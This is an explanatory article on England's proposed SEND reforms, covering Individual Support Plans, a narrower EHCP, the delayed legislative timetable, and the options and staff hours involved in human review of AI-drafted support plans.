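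The government would specify what an ISP must include, such as the child's barriers to learning, the provision, any reasonable adjustments and the intended outcomes. For Filip, the imaginary slow reader, the barrier would be guessing at long words, and the provision would be his three sessions a week. Getting texts a day early might count as a reasonable adjustment, and the intended outcome would be reading 14 of the 20 test words. His current plan already covers nearly all of this.

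The format of support plans would change more than their content. Every school would use the same digital layout, so that a secondary school could read what a primary school had written. Staff would develop each plan with the parents, review it at least once a year and update it in between. Ofsted would look at the quality of the plans when it inspects a school.

The Department for Education also wants the SENCO's job to become "more strategic and less administrative". If that happens, class teachers may write more of the plans, including the less experienced teachers who find an AI draft hardest to check.

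Parents could complain to the school if it refused to write an ISP or if they disagreed with the plan's contents. The Department for Education promises in *Radical expansion in rights for children with SEND* (2026) to add an independent SEND expert to the panel that hears these complaints. Parents could not appeal to the SEND Tribunal over an ISP's contents. The Department's *Information Sheet for parents of SEND CYP in mainstream* confirms that they could still go to the Tribunal if the school failed to make reasonable adjustments for a disability.

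A duty to write a support plan is weaker than a duty to deliver the support in it. The consultation proposes requiring schools to "record and monitor" needs and provision in an ISP. The Department for Education's *What parents of children and young people with SEND need to know* adds that the support children are entitled to "will be written into the law", but doesn't explain what a parent could do, beyond complaining, if that support were never provided. The bill will have to specify this. Amanda Allard of the Council for Disabled Children said many parents would welcome the new duty but would want to understand how accountability would work.

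### A narrower EHCP

EHCPs would continue for fewer kinds of need. Only a child who needed a Specialist Provision Package could have an EHCP. The government would define these packages, each describing the support for a group of children with similar complex needs. The consultation suggested about seven packages, but a senior official has since said it would be "fine" to have more (Lucas, 2026, *More SEND packages than planned 'fine', says DfE boss*).

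| | ISP | Future EHCP |
|---|---|---|
| Who has one | Every pupil with SEND | Pupils who need a specialist package |
| Who is in charge of it | The school or college | The council, working with the school |
| Educational content | Day-to-day support | Entitlements from the package |
| Usual review | By the school, at least yearly | By the council, at the end of each key stage |
| Main route for disputes | School complaints panel | Mediation, then the Tribunal |

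Under the proposals, a child with an EHCP would also have an ISP. At present, the three 45-minute language sessions for the nine-year-old girl from earlier sections belong in section F of her EHCP, and the council must secure them. After the change, her EHCP would guarantee the provision in her package, and her school would set out the detailed support in her ISP. The school would also take on the legal duty to deliver the educational part of the EHCP.

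This would let staff change the sessions without waiting for the council to amend a legal document. But a parent who wanted to know whether "regular" had replaced "three 45-minute sessions" would need to check the ISP. The school could have drafted it with AI, and the Tribunal would not rewrite it.

Chetwynd's petition, *Protect legal right to support for children with SEND*, raises a related objection, that generic packages could replace individual plans. It attracted more than 40,000 signatures before it closed in October. The government replied that its reforms would strengthen schools' duties and that EHCPs would still secure support for complex needs.

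### The timetable, and where it stands

The consultation closed in May. As of early December 2026, the government has published neither its response nor a bill, and several other dates have slipped:

| Step | Original plan | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New staff training | From September 2026 | Courses due by autumn 2027 |
| Draft specialist packages | Autumn 2026 | Due with the bill |
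| Draft legislation | Autumn 2026 | Bill due early in 2027 |
| ISP duty and new assessments begin | September 2029 | No new date, but at risk |
| First pupils with EHCPs move over | September 2030 | No new date |

The training date comes from Chantler-Hicks (2026), in *Promised SEND training courses set to start in autumn 2027*.

If Filip is in Year 5 this school year, he would be in Year 8 when the duty began, so his secondary school would write his first ISP. Pupils who already have EHCPs in mainstream schools would keep them until they finished primary school, secondary school or college. Near that point, the council would assess whether they needed a specialist package. Anyone with a special school place in September 2029 could stay in special school until they finished their education.

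The Department for Education expects the share of pupils with EHCPs to rise further, then return to "around today's level" by 2035. The department gave that level as 5.3%, but the January 2026 census put the share at 6.0%, so the fall would have to be larger than the consultation implied.

In *What's happening with the SEND reforms?*, published in Tes in October, Norden (2026) asked where the plans stood under a new prime minister and a new education secretary, Lucy Powell. The change in government has so far delayed the reforms, but the government has not dropped them. On 3 November, Tes' *SEND reform bill unlikely to be published until new year* (2026) reported that the DfE adviser Christine Lenehan expected a bill early in 2027. Powell told MPs much the same that week.

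According to Greensheets' *SEND reforms face potential delay* (2026), Powell plans to publish the bill together with the consultation response, the specialist packages and new national standards for inclusion. Powell also said the government would take as long as it needed to get the law right, which leaves room for another delay. Other parts of the programme are going ahead, and in October the DfE approved more than nine in ten of the local reform plans (Lucas, 2026, *More than 9 in 10 local SEND reform plans approved by DfE*).

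The content could still change too. In *Early 2027 for Education and SEND Bill*, published on the parent-led site Special Needs Jungle, Tirraoro (2026) asked how far ministers would retreat from their plans for families' rights, and wrote that parents' trust depended on the answer. In *Let's scrutinise it* (2026), the site also called for ministers to publish a draft bill now so that Parliament can examine it first. The DfE plans to consult separately on a new SEND code of practice after it publishes its response to the first consultation, so schools may not know exactly what an ISP requires until some time after the bill appears.

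### Will the digital system draft plans with AI?

The government doesn't seem to have published a decision on whether to build AI drafting into the ISP system. It has promised schools a digital system for recording needs and support, but in March the minister Georgia Gould said officials were still exploring how to design it. In her answer, published by Parallel Parliament, she described saving staff time by keeping information in one place and cutting duplicate records, but didn't mention AI.

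The consultation's section on technology is favourable to AI in general, including its use to reduce teachers' workload. The Department for Education's *Special Educational Needs and Disabilities Reform Child's rights impact assessment* (2026) commits the department to considering privacy and algorithmic bias, and to keeping professional judgement central. A system could be consistent with all of this with or without an AI drafting button.

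A good digital form might save much of the time that AI would. It could carry last year's plan forward, fill in a pupil's attendance and send the finished plan to the next school without a language model. AI would then save less typing, though it could still help with long reports.

A feature that suggests the support would be riskier. Under the proposals, ISPs for many pupils should include interventions from the National Inclusion Standards, which will contain a digital library of evidence-backed approaches. An obvious product would match a teacher's description of a child to an intervention from the library. That would come close to deciding provision, which the May 2026 guidance leaves to people. A drop-down menu could have a similar effect without AI, as American teachers' repetitive plans show.

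A national system would also make problems easier to find. A single school writes too few plans to notice if a tool suggests different help for boys and girls, but the DfE could test one shared tool on thousands of paired examples that differ only in the pupil's sex. It would need to do this before launch, because any bias would affect children across the country.

### How much reviewing would the present wording require?

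If every pupil on SEN support or with an EHCP in the January 2026 school census had an ISP, there would be 1,858,327 of them, not counting students in colleges. Half an hour's review of each would take:

1,858,327 × 0.5 hours = about 929,000 hours a year

A full-time teacher's contract normally covers 1,265 hours of directed time a year, so this is the working time of about 735 teachers. The total depends heavily on how long a review takes and how often schools have to do one:

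| Review | What it might involve | One a year per pupil | Three a year per pupil |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | Comparing the draft with half a page of notes | 310,000 hours | 929,000 hours |
| 30 minutes | Also checking recent reports and asking the teacher | 929,000 hours | 2.8 million hours |
| 60 minutes | Going back through a thick file | 1.9 million hours | 5.6 million hours |

These figures assume that AI helps to draft every plan. If it helped with half of them, the hours would halve, because the rule covers only documents that AI helped to write. The review times are guesses, since the guidance doesn't define "significant".

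Councils issued about 111,000 new EHCPs and completed about 339,000 reviews in 2025. If a school wrote one document for each, the present rule on statutory documents covers roughly 450,000 documents a year. Adding a yearly ISP for every pupil with SEND would raise the total to about five times that number.

On the earlier estimate, AI would save Filip's school about 35 hours a year on 93 plans and updates. Reviewing all 93 for half an hour each would take 46.5 hours, so it would be quicker for the SENCO to write them without AI. If only one version a year for each of the 31 pupils needed a full review, the reviews would take 15.5 hours. The school would then keep more than half of the saving, minus any time spent checking the smaller updates.

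Which version of an ISP counts as the statutory document would matter a great deal. The guidance refers to "writing or finalising" such documents, but staff would keep changing an ISP and might never finalise it. Moving Filip's sessions to the start of the day shouldn't require another half-hour review, but replacing them with a weekly group probably should.

On the strict reading of the guidance, AI may not draft any statutory document. Schools would then lose permission to draft support plans with AI on the day the law changed, even if the plans stayed the same. The DfE can avoid this by rewriting the course, which it has already updated once and could update again before 2029.

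### Keep the line at legal status

The simplest choice is to keep the current wording and treat every ISP as a statutory document. Staff would not have to judge how risky each plan was, and parents would know that a qualified person had to check any AI draft properly.

It would also fit the government's claim to be expanding children's rights. *The Unacceptable Truth* (Tirraoro, 2026), from the same parent-led site, lists 20 legal rights that the site thinks the reforms put at risk. The list isn't about AI, but parents who already doubt that an ISP will protect their child would probably see a lighter rule on AI drafting as further evidence that it won't.

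The main objection is workload. Ministers heard in September that teacher burnout could undermine the reforms, according to Tes' *Government warned of 'critical' risks to SEND reforms* (2026). Walker (2026), in *Success of SEND reforms will hinge on whether staff can cope*, also argued that the whole programme depends on staff capacity. If a proper review takes longer than writing the plan by hand, some staff will stop using AI, and others will sign off drafts after a quick look. Those quick sign-offs would protect children less than an easier rule that staff actually followed.

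The DfE could keep using legal status to decide which documents need a significant review, but exempt ISPs. This would reduce the hours spent on review, but it would exempt the wrong document. The girl's EHCP would get a significant review, while the ISP that lists her three weekly sessions would not.

### Draw the line at the kind of decision

Another approach is to ask what the AI did to the plan, whatever the plan's legal status. The guidance already does this in part, since it rules out using AI to decide whether a pupil has SEN or what provision they get, with no exceptions. Applied to ISPs, the rule might work like this:

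| Task | Role for AI | Human check |
|---|---|---|
| Put agreed support under the standard headings | Can draft | Compare with the notes |
| Summarise a file for the next school | Can draft | Compare with the file, looking for omissions |
| Choose an intervention or set an outcome | None in the decision | Staff decide with the family first |
| Reduce or end support | None in the decision | Staff decide with the family first |

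This approach puts the effort where a mistake would do the most harm, and a new law wouldn't change that. It also fits the call in February by ASCL, the school leaders' union, for reform from the ground up with schools and colleges "in the driving seat". The people who know the child would make the choices, and the tool would only write them up.

It is hard to tell when a decision has been made. A tool that summarises Filip's file and leaves out his hearing loss has affected his support, even though nobody asked it to decide anything. An inspector reading the finished plan also couldn't tell whether Filip's teacher chose the target or accepted one from the draft. The digital form could help if staff had to enter the outcome and the support before generating any text. The form would then record what people had decided, and staff and inspectors could compare that record with the draft.

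### Set one review standard for every plan

The DfE could instead set a minimum check for all ISPs, including those written without AI. The girl loses the same sessions whether a language model or a tired teacher leaves them out, and some teachers copy and paste from other children's plans.

The Department for Education has suggested several ways to assure the quality of ISPs, including peer review within a group of schools and audits by outside experts. It didn't link these to AI, but they would work for AI drafts too. Suppose each plan's author spent ten minutes checking it against the notes once a year, and a second person reviewed one plan in ten for half an hour. The authors' checks would take about 310,000 hours and the second reviews about 93,000. The total of 403,000 hours is less than half the 929,000 needed to review every plan for half an hour.

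The second reviewer could be the SENCO or someone from a neighbouring school. An outside reviewer would be more independent and could spot vague wording or a recommendation missing from a report. But they wouldn't know that Filip hated missing art, and the school would have to share his information with them. Checking only a sample of plans would miss most individual mistakes, so schools would need to deliberately include some higher-risk plans, such as those for pupils changing school or losing support.

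Unions would probably object to a new check on plans that teachers already write without AI. Matt Wrack, general secretary of the teaching union NASUWT, told Greensheets that badly planned reforms could push more responsibility onto teachers with no guarantee of better results. The school leaders' union NAHT has said the reforms need enough funding and support services to succeed. Reviewers would also need training. nasen (2026) noted in its consultation response that a lot of SEND training already exists. However, staff would need practice at finding omissions in a fluent draft, which is a fairly new skill.

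A review can also become one more form to fill in. Smith (2026) argues in *Beyond EHCPs* that inclusion needs more than a document. Even a perfectly checked ISP would not help Filip if nobody taught the sessions. The yearly review should therefore include the number of sessions that took place, which a teaching assistant can count from a register in a minute or two.

The DfE could combine this standard with a rule based on decisions. It is still designing the form that schools would use, and fields for who chose the support, who checked the draft and how many sessions took place would be much easier to add now than after schools had written more than a million plans.
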